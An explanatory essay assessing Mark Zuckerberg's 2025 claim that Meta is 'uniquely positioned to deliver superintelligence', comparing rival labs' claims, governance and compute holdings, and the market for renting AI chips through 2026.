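# Claims that one company is uniquely positioned to deliver superintelligence, and how to assess them

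## The claim and its background

On 30 June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, sent his staff a memo announcing a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and earns most of its revenue from advertising. In the memo, which Fortune obtained and printed in full, Zuckerberg wrote that the company was "uniquely positioned to deliver superintelligence to the world". Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. No company had built it by then, so the claim was a forecast, and Meta was behind its main rivals at the time. Other developers have made similar claims for themselves, but Zuckerberg's is well suited to examination because he listed his reasons.

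### The memo of June 2025

The new division combined the teams behind Meta's Llama models, the product teams, the older research group FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) and a new lab for the next generation of models. Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, became chief AI officer as part of a deal in which Meta invested $14.3 billion in his firm. Nat Friedman, who had run the code-hosting site GitHub, took charge of AI products and applied research.

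Meta had reasons to reorganise. Fortune reported that its latest models, Llama 4, had fallen short of expectations, and critics accused the company of publishing misleading test results for them. Meta had repeatedly delayed the largest version, Behemoth. It also had no "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering, and was losing ground to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

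Zuckerberg indirectly conceded the gap. He promised two more versions of Llama and, in parallel, research on a new generation of models "to get to the frontier in the next year or so", which implies that Meta was not there yet. That phrase is the closest the memo comes to a deadline. It points to roughly the middle of 2026, and it refers to catching up with other companies' best models. He gave no date for superintelligence, saying only that it was "coming into sight".

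Zuckerberg gave four grounds for the claim, each in one sentence. The first was that Meta's business can pay for "significantly more compute than smaller labs", compute being the computing power used to train and run AI models. He did not name the smaller labs, but the description fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no advertising business, and leaves out Google and Microsoft. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org*, pointed out on the day of the memo that Google and Microsoft were also putting tens of billions of dollars into data centres. OpenAI had said that it and its partners would invest $500 billion in the coming years. Meta's advertising revenue of more than $40 billion a quarter set it apart from a start-up, but not from Google.

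Zuckerberg next cited "deeper experience building and growing products that reach billions of people". He did not say whose experience he was comparing it with. The closest he came to a figure was earlier in the memo, where he wrote that Meta AI, the company's assistant, had more than a billion monthly users. Those people used it across Meta's existing apps, so the number reflects the apps' reach at least as much as any demand for the assistant.

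The memo's third reason was that Meta leads in AI glasses and other wearable devices. It didn't explain how this bears on superintelligence, but Zuckerberg did a month later. He said that glasses can capture what the wearer sees and hears, and that he expects such devices to become people's main computers. If he is right, the company that makes the glasses will control an important way for AI to reach its users. This is a bet on a future market, and someone still has to develop the AI that the glasses use.

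Finally, he wrote that Meta's "company structure" allows it to act with "vastly greater conviction and boldness". He did not say which feature of the structure he meant. The most likely one is his own control of the company, since he has elsewhere called Meta founder-controlled. A founder with that much power can spend heavily for years before a project pays off, or persist just as long in a mistake, and the memo doesn't help readers tell the two apart.

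Two of these grounds, product experience and glasses, concern getting AI to people once it exists. The other two, money and company structure, only allow Meta to try to build it. None of the four is technical. Zuckerberg did not write that Meta had a better model, a better training method or a research result that rivals lacked, and the state of Llama 4 would have made such claims hard to defend.

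Instead of a technical lead, Zuckerberg pointed to the people Meta had hired. The memo lists eleven new researchers with their past achievements. Seven had helped to build OpenAI's models, and most of the others came from Google or Anthropic. Zuckerberg wrote that he was "optimistic" that this "influx of talent", together with the two parallel lines of model development, would let Meta deliver on its promise. He put this after the four grounds and worded it more tentatively, which seems right, because researchers just hired away from rivals are a strange basis for a claim to be unique. Meta had also recently lost important Llama researchers to competitors.

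Zuckerberg's memo does not list data among the grounds either, which is surprising because Meta holds two decades of posts, photographs and videos from billions of people. The omission may not mean much, since the memo is short and was meant to introduce a new team, and Meta may have avoided the subject because its data practices were under legal and ethical scrutiny. Still, anyone who counts data among Meta's advantages is adding to the case Zuckerberg made.

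### What the terms mean

Superintelligence has no agreed formal definition, as Goldman noted, and no agreed test. The word usually covers scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skill as well as technical work. It describes AI more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), an equally loose term for AI that roughly matches people across a wide range of tasks.

Looser uses of the term are common, and they make it easier to claim success. Fortune's summary of the memo described superintelligence as AI that performs beyond human level at most cognitive tasks, which drops the "greatly" of the stricter definition and weakens "nearly all" to "most". CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*, from August 2026, describes it more simply still, as a theoretical AI with cognitive abilities superior to those of humans. Zuckerberg did not define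 the word in the memo. He has since applied it to single professions, imagining a "superintelligent lawyer" and a "cybersecurity superintelligence", but a system could fit either label and be mediocre at everything else. A claim to be the one company able to deliver superintelligence is therefore hard to test until the person making it says which meaning they intend.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, so a model can lose that status without changing if others overtake it. The cutoff is partly a matter of choice. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, counts a model as frontier if it scores above 50 on the firm's own index. By that standard, two companies had a frontier model in early June 2026 and six had one by the middle of July. Meta was among the six by a single point, so a slightly higher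 cutoff would have excluded it.

Compute comes from specialised chips, which developers install by the hundreds of thousands in data centres and use both to train models and to run them. In training, a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text and other material and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model performs well. Running the model means using the finished parameters to answer requests. The developer pays the large cost of training once per model, but the cost of running it recurs with every request and so grows with the number of users. This running cost can be considerable. According to the figures in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, running that Anthropic model at its highest setting costs $26.54 per task in the firm's tests, and a task takes about 44 minutes.

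This distinction complicates Zuckerberg's first ground. Meta may well have more compute than a smaller lab, but it intends to serve billions of people, many of them for free, so it must use much of that compute to run models and can train better ones only with what remains. Meta counts both its reach and its compute as advantages, but serving so many people reduces the compute advantage to some extent.

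### Personal superintelligence

The memo gives Meta's goal as "personal superintelligence for everyone", which is the company's own phrase and not a technical category that researchers use. Zuckerberg explained it in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter of 30 July 2025. He described an AI that knows its users deeply, understands their goals and helps achieve them, whether they want to make something, have an adventure or be a better friend. He wrote that others in the industry, whom he did not name, instead want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

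"Personal" thus describes who directs the AI and for whose benefit, not how capable it is. A fairly ordinary assistant can be personal in every sense that Zuckerberg listed, so Meta could make real progress on personal AI without making any toward superintelligence. Zuckerberg also claimed less in the letter than in the memo. He wrote that Meta had the resources and expertise to build the infrastructure, and the capability and will to bring new technology to billions of people, but he did not repeat that it was uniquely placed to do so.

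Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay of about 6,500 words. It describes the same aim in more detail. Everyone would have a personal agent, an AI that acts for its user around the clock, looks after their health, finances, career and household, and can be reached through any device, including glasses. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people. People who want more compute would pay for it through an auction, which Zuckerberg expects to keep prices as low as possible. He also promised a private mode in which not even Meta could see a user's information.

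Zuckerberg spent much of the essay arguing that wide distribution is safe as well as desirable. People hold conflicting values, he reasoned, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to all of them. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argued, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, whereas if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He drew the same conclusion for cybersecurity and business, and inferred that safety depends on a balance of power among many people with comparable tools. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he added that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk others discuss.

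The argument is in tension with the 2025 claim. Zuckerberg now wrote that the balance would be stronger if several frontier labs had models with different values that could check one another. On that view, it would be bad for any one company, including Meta, to be the only possible source of superintelligence. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports a related objection from Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who said that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the models were fully open.

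The essay presents Meta's purpose as what sets it apart. Zuckerberg called Meta "the company primarily focused on building personal superintelligence for everyone" and wrote that most other labs build for companies, governments and other institutions. This claim is weaker than the memo's, because a company can be the only one with a goal without being better placed than others to achieve it. It is also not obvious that Meta is the only company with this goal. OpenAI's ChatGPT began as a free consumer product, and according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, hundreds of millions of people use AI every day, most of them for free.

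Two of the original grounds also look different in the essay. Zuckerberg still described Meta as founder-controlled, but he wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed, and he gave Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. This limits, though perhaps only mildly, the freedom of action he had praised a year earlier. He also wrote that Meta and others must build a great deal of compute, but he didn't say how much Meta has. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, went through the text word by word and found that it gives no figure for compute or capital spending and names no current model or rival lab. The four sentences in the memo are more useful for comparing Meta's position with that of its competitors.

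### The leading developers in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models, but their order depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the highest-ranked model from any other developer. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which compares models on work in eleven specialised fields, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first. On Arena, where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google held the top three places and Meta held fourth, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report. Other competitors include Meta, SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI, Z AI, DeepSeek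 and Alibaba. Several of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these trailed the leader by 12 points when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October.

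## What "uniquely positioned" would have to mean

Zuckerberg's claim could mean that only Meta can deliver superintelligence, that Meta is more likely to do so than any other company, or merely that no other company has the same combination of traits. These readings need very different amounts of evidence.

### Three readings

On the strict, literal reading, only Meta can deliver superintelligence, so a single capable rival makes the claim false. Zuckerberg did not say how long the other companies would be unable to build it, but anyone who defends the strict reading has to, because several companies might succeed given enough decades.

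The comparative reading is easier to satisfy, since Meta only has to be more likely to succeed than any other single company. People often mean something like this when they say a company is leading a race. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in "pole position" in June, ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting", particularly as Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out.

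A favourite can have a low chance of winning. Suppose six companies are competing and one of the six is certain to get there first. If the favourite has a 30% chance and the other five have 14% each, the favourite is more than twice as likely to win as any rival, but it will probably lose. A favourite among six could have a chance of only about 17%, or even lower if all six might fail.

Those figures concern reaching superintelligence first. Several companies can each have a good chance of reaching it at some point, and a company with a 60% chance of doing so is hardly in a special position when two rivals have 55%.

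The favourite also depends on which companies one compares. *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the market-data firm PitchBook, profiles a "Frontier Five" of Databricks, Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence. It covers only private companies, so it leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta. The winner of that comparison might be an excellent investment without being the favourite to build superintelligence.

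The combination reading is true of Meta but nearly uninformative. No other company has Meta's mix of social networks, advertising income, AI glasses and a controlling founder. But every company is unique on a list drawn up to fit it, including companies with no chance of building superintelligence. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which absorbed his AI developer xAI in February 2026, is one example. The *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, calls SpaceX the only company building the infrastructure of the future "across space, connectivity, and AI", which are the names of its three business segments.

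A company's combination of strengths matters only if together they produce something that rivals can't get another way. That is a separate claim about what the combination does, and anyone who makes it needs to argue for it. The phrase "uniquely positioned" makes it easy to skip that argument, because a speaker can defend the claim that no rival has the same combination while the audience hears that no rival can deliver superintelligence.

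### The argument behind the claim

Companies seldom spell out why having more of something would let them build superintelligence when others can't. For any given resource, the reasoning would have to go roughly like this:

1. The company has more of the resource than its rivals.
2. Rivals cannot buy, rent, copy or replace it in time.
3. More of the resource yields more capable models at the frontier.
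4. The resulting capability lead lasts long enough to matter.
5. The company can turn the model into something people use.

If all five premises hold, the company will have a better model than its rivals for some time, and people will use it. That model still might not be superintelligence, because it may not be possible to reach superintelligence by making today's kind of model more capable. This uncertainty affects all the leading developers, so it doesn't favour one over another.

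The strict reading requires that no rival, including Google, can match the resource, while the comparative reading requires only that most rivals find it slow or expensive to match. The claimant must also specify what "in time" and "long enough to matter" mean, because a three-month lead might be enough to launch a product first but far too short to keep its customers.

Each premise can fail on its own. Google researchers described the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI's ChatGPT relies on it (Dataconomy, 2025). Google had the idea first, but rivals could copy it once the paper was published.

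All five premises also have to be true. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together only about 33%. The company's chance of success may be higher, because it could succeed by a route the argument leaves out, such as a lucky research discovery. A company with several resources also has several arguments of this form, and only one has to work. But those arguments share weak points. If no capability lead lasts in this industry, for example, the fourth premise fails for compute, talent and data alike.

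Zuckerberg's four grounds concern only having more compute and getting a finished model to users. He gave no reason to believe the hard parts of the argument, which are that large rivals can't match Meta's resources, that those resources produce better models and that a lead would last.

His word "deliver" makes the gap easier to miss. A company with billions of users could deliver superintelligence by licensing it from whoever built it. The company's reach would then be valuable, but it would be no reason to expect that the company could build superintelligence itself.

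### Barney's test for a lasting advantage

Management scholars have long studied the general question of when a company's resources let it stay ahead of competitors. In *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (1991), Jay Barney proposed that a resource can give a lasting advantage if it is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to substitute. Competitors imitate a resource by acquiring the same thing, for instance by building an equally large data centre. They substitute for it by getting the same result another way, such as with a training method that needs fewer chips. In *The Future of Resource Based Theory* (2011), Barney credits the point about substitutes to Dierickx and Cool (1989).

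The indicators fit the five premises fairly well. A resource is rare if the company has more of it than its rivals do, and valuable here if more of it yields more capable models. Difficulty of imitation and difficulty of substitution both correspond to the premise that rivals cannot buy, rent, copy or replace it. *The RBV*, a review of criticisms of Barney's "resource-based view", includes his further condition that the company's organisation can absorb and apply what it owns. This matches the premise about turning a model into something people use. It also applies to turning chips and researchers into a good model, and Llama 4 suggests that Meta's difficulty in 2025 was with that step.

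Barney's list has no condition that corresponds to the premise that the lead lasts. He assumed from the start that differences in resources between firms are stable over time. Whether they are stable in AI is one of the main points in dispute, so anyone making the argument has to defend that premise separately.

Critics have argued that the theory is nearly circular. If a resource counts as valuable because it helps a firm do better than its competitors, then firms with valuable resources do better by definition. To avoid this, anyone who cites a company's compute or users as an advantage has to show that more compute or more users lead to better models, and has to measure the models without looking at who has the compute or the users.

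The critics also pointed out that quite different mixes of resources can be equally valuable to the firms that hold them, in which case none gives an advantage. This is a serious problem for the combination reading, because Meta's mix can differ from Google's without being better.

Founder control, which is probably what Zuckerberg meant by "company structure", shows how the test works. Management theory treats chief executives as a resource whose quality varies between firms, but founder control isn't rare among frontier developers. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82% of the votes after its share offering. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its own planned offering, a company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. So at least two of Meta's competitors can also have any boldness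 that comes from founder control.

### What other companies claim

SpaceX's wording comes closest to Zuckerberg's. In its June 2026 prospectus, SpaceX says it believes it is "uniquely positioned to deploy and operate data centers in orbit", where sunlight is nearly constant, and that these could eventually cost less than data centres on the ground. It describes the technical problem as one that "only we can solve at scale in the near term", and lists being the only company capable of building orbital compute at scale among its historic milestones. These are claims of strict uniqueness, but they concern a way of supplying compute, not superintelligence. SpaceX expects to begin launching the satellites in 2028 at the earliest, and warns that the project may never be commercially viable.

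SpaceX makes a more complete case than Zuckerberg did because it addresses all five premises. It believes that it owns the largest AI training clusters on Earth and that no rival can match its rockets and satellite production. It writes that for complex tasks compute is "directly correlated with the quality of intelligence". It argues that cheaper computing therefore brings better models and more users, which strengthens its lead. To reach users, it has its social network X and its Grok models, which together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, about 117 million of whom used Grok's AI features. It also counts X's roughly 350 million daily posts as data that others lack.

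SpaceX's own business dealings weaken the argument. In May 2026 it agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, more than four times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's whole AI segment. So a rival with money can rent the resource. SpaceX keeps some advantage, since either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months, and SpaceX says it has enough capacity for its own models as well. But Anthropic makes better models than SpaceX, which counts against the theory that the owner of the hardware should win.

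SpaceX also writes that Grok reached frontier-level results on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, within two years of the first Grok model, and that other leading developers took longer. Counting from the release of a company's first model favours latecomers, because a company that starts in 2023 can learn from everything its competitors have published by then.

Musk was less exclusive when he spoke informally. In August 2025 he named Google as the top contender in AI, and Dataconomy quotes him saying the major AI companies "will continue to prosper, as will xAI". These remarks are incompatible with the strict reading of the claim about his own company, unless he changed his mind in the ten months before the prospectus.

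Other outsiders have made a case for Google too. According to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), it had emerged as the established technology giant "best positioned to challenge OpenAI and Anthropic", partly because of its talented staff, though turbulence at the company could give Meta or SpaceX an opening. This claim compares Google only with other established giants, and it assumes that two younger companies are ahead. Google's investments make it harder still to say which single company is best placed, because Google will probably own part of Anthropic if Anthropic gets to superintelligence first. Dataconomy reports that Google held 14% of Anthropic and had also invested in Safe Superintelligence.

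Microsoft has claimed less. In November 2025 it set up a "humanist superintelligence" team under Mustafa Suleyman, its head of AI. Fortune (2025) quotes him as wanting a culture devoted to "the absolute frontier", but he acknowledged that the company would need several years to be fully on that path. The team's chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, came with him from the start-up Inflection, and several other members came from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta recruited from three of the same companies. If both can hire from the same places, experienced researchers are at least partly a resource that rivals can buy.

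Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published the essay *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, the same month as Zuckerberg's memo. He wrote that "humanity", not OpenAI in particular, was close to building superintelligence. He did mention three things that could favour his company: hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, existing AI tools would help researchers build better ones, and "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", meaning the scientific insights behind models such as GPT-4 and o3. But the last point also weakens the case for uniqueness. If the hardest insights already exist, a rival that has learned them can concentrate on the easier part. Nor did Altman argue that only one company should have superintelligence; he wanted it to be "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

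Rolfes calls Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, "the pure research bet". The bet is that a good enough idea can replace a great deal of compute and distribution, which would make most of Meta's list irrelevant. Meta seems to have taken the possibility seriously, because Fortune reports that it tried and failed to buy the company before assembling its own team. Sutskever's refusal is some evidence that even Meta can't buy every resource.

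Anthropic's case for its future lead rests on automating its own research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this, a risk it would not face if it were the only company able to build superintelligence.

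| Company | Resource it relies on | Who makes the case | What the case amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Money for compute, distribution, founder control | Zuckerberg | "Uniquely positioned" to deliver superintelligence |
| SpaceX | Compute on Earth and later in orbit, data from X | The company | "Uniquely positioned" to run data centres in orbit |
| Google | Talent | Musk, Axios | A top contender, or the best placed of the established giants |
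| Microsoft | Researchers, several of them from rivals | Suleyman | Aims for the frontier, but needs several years |
| OpenAI | Past research, AI tools for research, users | Altman | Superintelligence is close, for humanity in general |
| Safe Superintelligence | Research ideas | Rolfes | A bet on research alone |
| Anthropic | AI that improves AI | The company, as Mowshowitz reads it | Must automate AI research or lose to rivals |

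Of these seven, only Meta and SpaceX use the phrase "uniquely positioned", and they apply it to different things. Both could be right if orbital data centres don't matter much. But SpaceX also writes that control of the physical infrastructure will determine the future of AI. If that is true, and only SpaceX can build the most important infrastructure, then Meta can't be the only company able to deliver superintelligence.

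At most one company can be uniquely positioned in the strict sense, and there may be none. If six companies each claimed to be the only one able to build superintelligence, at least five would be wrong, so an outsider who knew nothing else about them should give each claim no more than a one in six chance. A company therefore has to point to something its competitors couldn't say about themselves with equal confidence, which rules out "we have a great deal of compute and excellent researchers."

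### The claim to be uniquely trustworthy

A company can also claim to be uniquely positioned because it would handle superintelligence better than others would. The company most likely to build superintelligence might be the least fit to handle it, so compute, talent and users are not evidence for or against this claim. The relevant evidence is how the company behaves when caution would put it at a disadvantage, which rules bind it, who can change those rules, and how its rivals compare.

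Anthropic has built much of its identity on this idea. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed. Contrary Research quotes him as saying that the founders trusted one another and believed that more compute alone would not give models good values. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) examines the strategy that followed. The reasoning is that a safety-focused lab has to compete at the frontier, because otherwise less careful labs will set it. From there, the careful lab can publish its safety practices and recruit the best safety researchers, and its rivals will feel pressure to match it.

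That strategy still depends on the five premises. A careful lab that falls behind has little influence on the frontier, so Anthropic needs the capability argument to hold and must also show that it is more trustworthy.

Anthropic's legal structure is part of the evidence. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. This looks like a real constraint on investors, but less of one on the founders, who according to Mowshowitz can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust resembles a good governance body more than an AI safety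 body.

Anthropic's conduct gives better evidence, but it is mixed. Dubach recounts that the company refused to relax its limits on military use, which led to a dispute over government contracts and a court fight. A company that only wanted to look principled could have found easier ways to do it. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own, and that it wants any other measures to apply to the whole industry. Meanwhile, it plans to automate AI research, which many people who worry about superintelligence consider one of the most dangerous steps.

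A company's warnings about its technology count for less than its conduct. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the company expects its views on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny" and "disproportionate regulatory action". These are unusual things to tell investors, but a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks. The warnings therefore show that Anthropic recognises the danger, but not that it would give anything up to reduce it.

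It is also hard to credit Anthropic with making its competitors more careful. Other labs have adopted similar safety frameworks, as one would expect if its example had worked. But Dubach points out that regulators were pressing all of them at the same time, which could explain the similarity equally well.

Other developers advertise their own virtues. SpaceX calls Grok "truth-seeking", Microsoft calls its project "humanist" and Meta promises a superintelligence that serves individuals. These are statements of intent, so they can't be used to rank the companies. All of them could be trustworthy, or none, whereas only one can be first. If several turned out to be trustworthy, Anthropic would have less reason to race, because its argument depends on whoever would otherwise lead being less careful.

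## Computing power and the money to buy it

In his memo, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta could pay for more compute than smaller labs. Six months later, at the end of 2025, Meta's AI lab probably had less compute than OpenAI and perhaps less than Anthropic. Meta owned more chips than either company rented, but it needed many of them to choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram.

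### Compute at the end of 2025

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they have. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that infers the numbers from companies' statements about electrical power, their spending and its own study of large data centres. It counts in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A chip twice as fast counts as two. The table combines estimates of chip use from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with ownership figures from its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

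| Company | Compute it owned (H100-equivalents) | Compute its AI lab used | 90% range for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google | About 5 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Most of what it used | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |
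| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | About 7 million together | No estimate | No estimate |

The figure in the last row comes from subtraction. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Meta and those three companies together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the five owned about 14 million. Subtracting Google's and Meta's shares leaves roughly 7 million for the other three.

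Google owned about three times as much compute as its lab, Google DeepMind, used. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Google's models for companies. DeepMind shares the other half with internal systems such as those that select advertisements. Outside analysts estimated that Meta split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025, and Zuckerberg has since given frontier AI priority.

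The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company discloses this division. DeepMind could have had more compute than OpenAI, and Meta's lab could have had more than Anthropic. The ownership figures also include chips that companies had bought but not yet switched on. If installation takes three months, Google had about 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents running.

The order may well have changed during 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. It reported having 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, and estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had 1.4. Some forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

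### Research or customers

Two developers with equal compute can have very different amounts left for building better models after serving their users. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to run models for users and the other half for research and development. Most of the research half probably went to experiments, since Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 the final training runs for the models OpenAI released used less than half of its research and development compute.

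Anthropic seems to spend a smaller share of its compute money on serving customers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that this cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while computing and infrastructure for research and development cost $9.7 billion. Parekh, who worked from press reports on a draft of the same prospectus, gives a total of nearly $9 billion for all compute, so the research figure may include other expenses. Serving customers took about a fifth of the money by Kahn's figures, or just over a quarter of Parekh's total.

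If Anthropic had divided its chips that way at the end of 2025, it would have had around 0.9 million H100-equivalents for research and development, about the same as half of OpenAI's total. This calculation is rough because it applies one year's spending to the previous year's chips, but OpenAI could have had almost no lead in the compute used to build the next model, despite having nearly 50% more compute in total.

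### What takes time to copy

Installing chips is now fairly quick. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI compute, needed about three months to get delivered hardware working in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. Finding the power and the sites takes much longer. In July 2026, the data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease with Anthropic for about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that TeraWulf will deliver the capacity in stages across 2027 and 2028.

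Money doesn't guarantee that a site will open on schedule, or at all. A gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity typically costs more than $50 billion, and Parekh counts at least 47 large American projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein considered only about 35% of the planned projects credible. A company with working sites therefore has a head start over one that has only announced them.

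Chips are scarce too. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged to get about 3.5 gigawatts' worth of Google's chips through the chip company Broadcom, but according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, they will arrive between 2027 and 2031.

Designing its own AI chips, called TPUs, gives Google another advantage. Epoch AI attributes Google's first place among compute owners to these chips. They make Google less dependent on Nvidia, and a rival seeking the same independence would need years to design a competitive chip and its software. Amazon also has its own line of AI chips, called Trainium.

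But a rival can use these chips without designing any. Anthropic rents both kinds, and at the end of 2025 an Amazon campus in Indiana was supplying it with about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium alone. Google still gains something from owning the design, because Anthropic has to pay its suppliers' profit margins and accept their decisions about how many chips to sell. Anthropic also had to write software that assigns work to four different families of chips, which it said took "years of significant investment to build" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

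xAI gives some idea of how long a newcomer needs. Musk founded it in 2023, and by the end of 2025 its two data-centre complexes in Memphis held about 550,000 H100-equivalents. That was around a third of OpenAI's total, from a standing start, in less than three years. Most companies couldn't do this, but Meta's rivals are not most companies.

### The rental market

The rental market is the best test of the premise that rivals cannot obtain compute in time, and SpaceX's contracts are the clearest example.

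On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, the older of SpaceX's two Memphis complexes. Epoch AI estimates this capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of what Anthropic was using five months earlier. SpaceX phased it in during May and June, so Anthropic got in about two months what would have taken it years to build.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX has grown substantially since SpaceX described it in its June prospectus. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares that description with Anthropic's October filing. Anthropic has now agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion, over terms that run into 2029. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, two and a half times the June rate. Both companies are also committed for longer. One of the deal's two agreements cannot be cancelled until January 2027 and the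 other until March 2027, after which either company can leave on 90 days' notice.

Google has the most AI compute of any company in the world, but it ran short and is also renting from SpaceX, a competitor. Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) reports, from a SpaceX filing of 5 June, that Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment. That comes to about $30 billion, and either side can again leave on 90 days' notice. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, quotes a Google spokesperson calling this "bridge capacity" to meet unexpectedly high demand from business customers.

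Smaller developers can also rent computing power if they have the money. According to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026), Reflection AI will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029.

A company that believed its chips would soon make it the only one with superintelligence would have little reason to lease hundreds of thousands of them to Anthropic and Google at any price. SpaceX may be renting out only what it can spare, and may be able to take the chips back when it needs them. Musk said that the short notice period in the original Anthropic deal was SpaceX's idea. But the rental income has become hard to give up. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of computing leases. Anthropic alone supplied 34.5% of the whole company's revenue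 that quarter, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by 杨 (2026) in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光*.

However, the market can't supply every buyer. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the chips if Anthropic left, because of "the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity". The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Google is also paying more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic agreed to pay in the original deal, though it may be getting newer chips.

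Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its competitors. It warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from its orders. Parekh reports that Anthropic has already asked its large cloud partners for more capacity than they were willing to provide. To depend on them less, it has begun leasing data centres that specialist firms, some with little operating history, will build and manage for it. The rent will come to $125.2 billion over five years.

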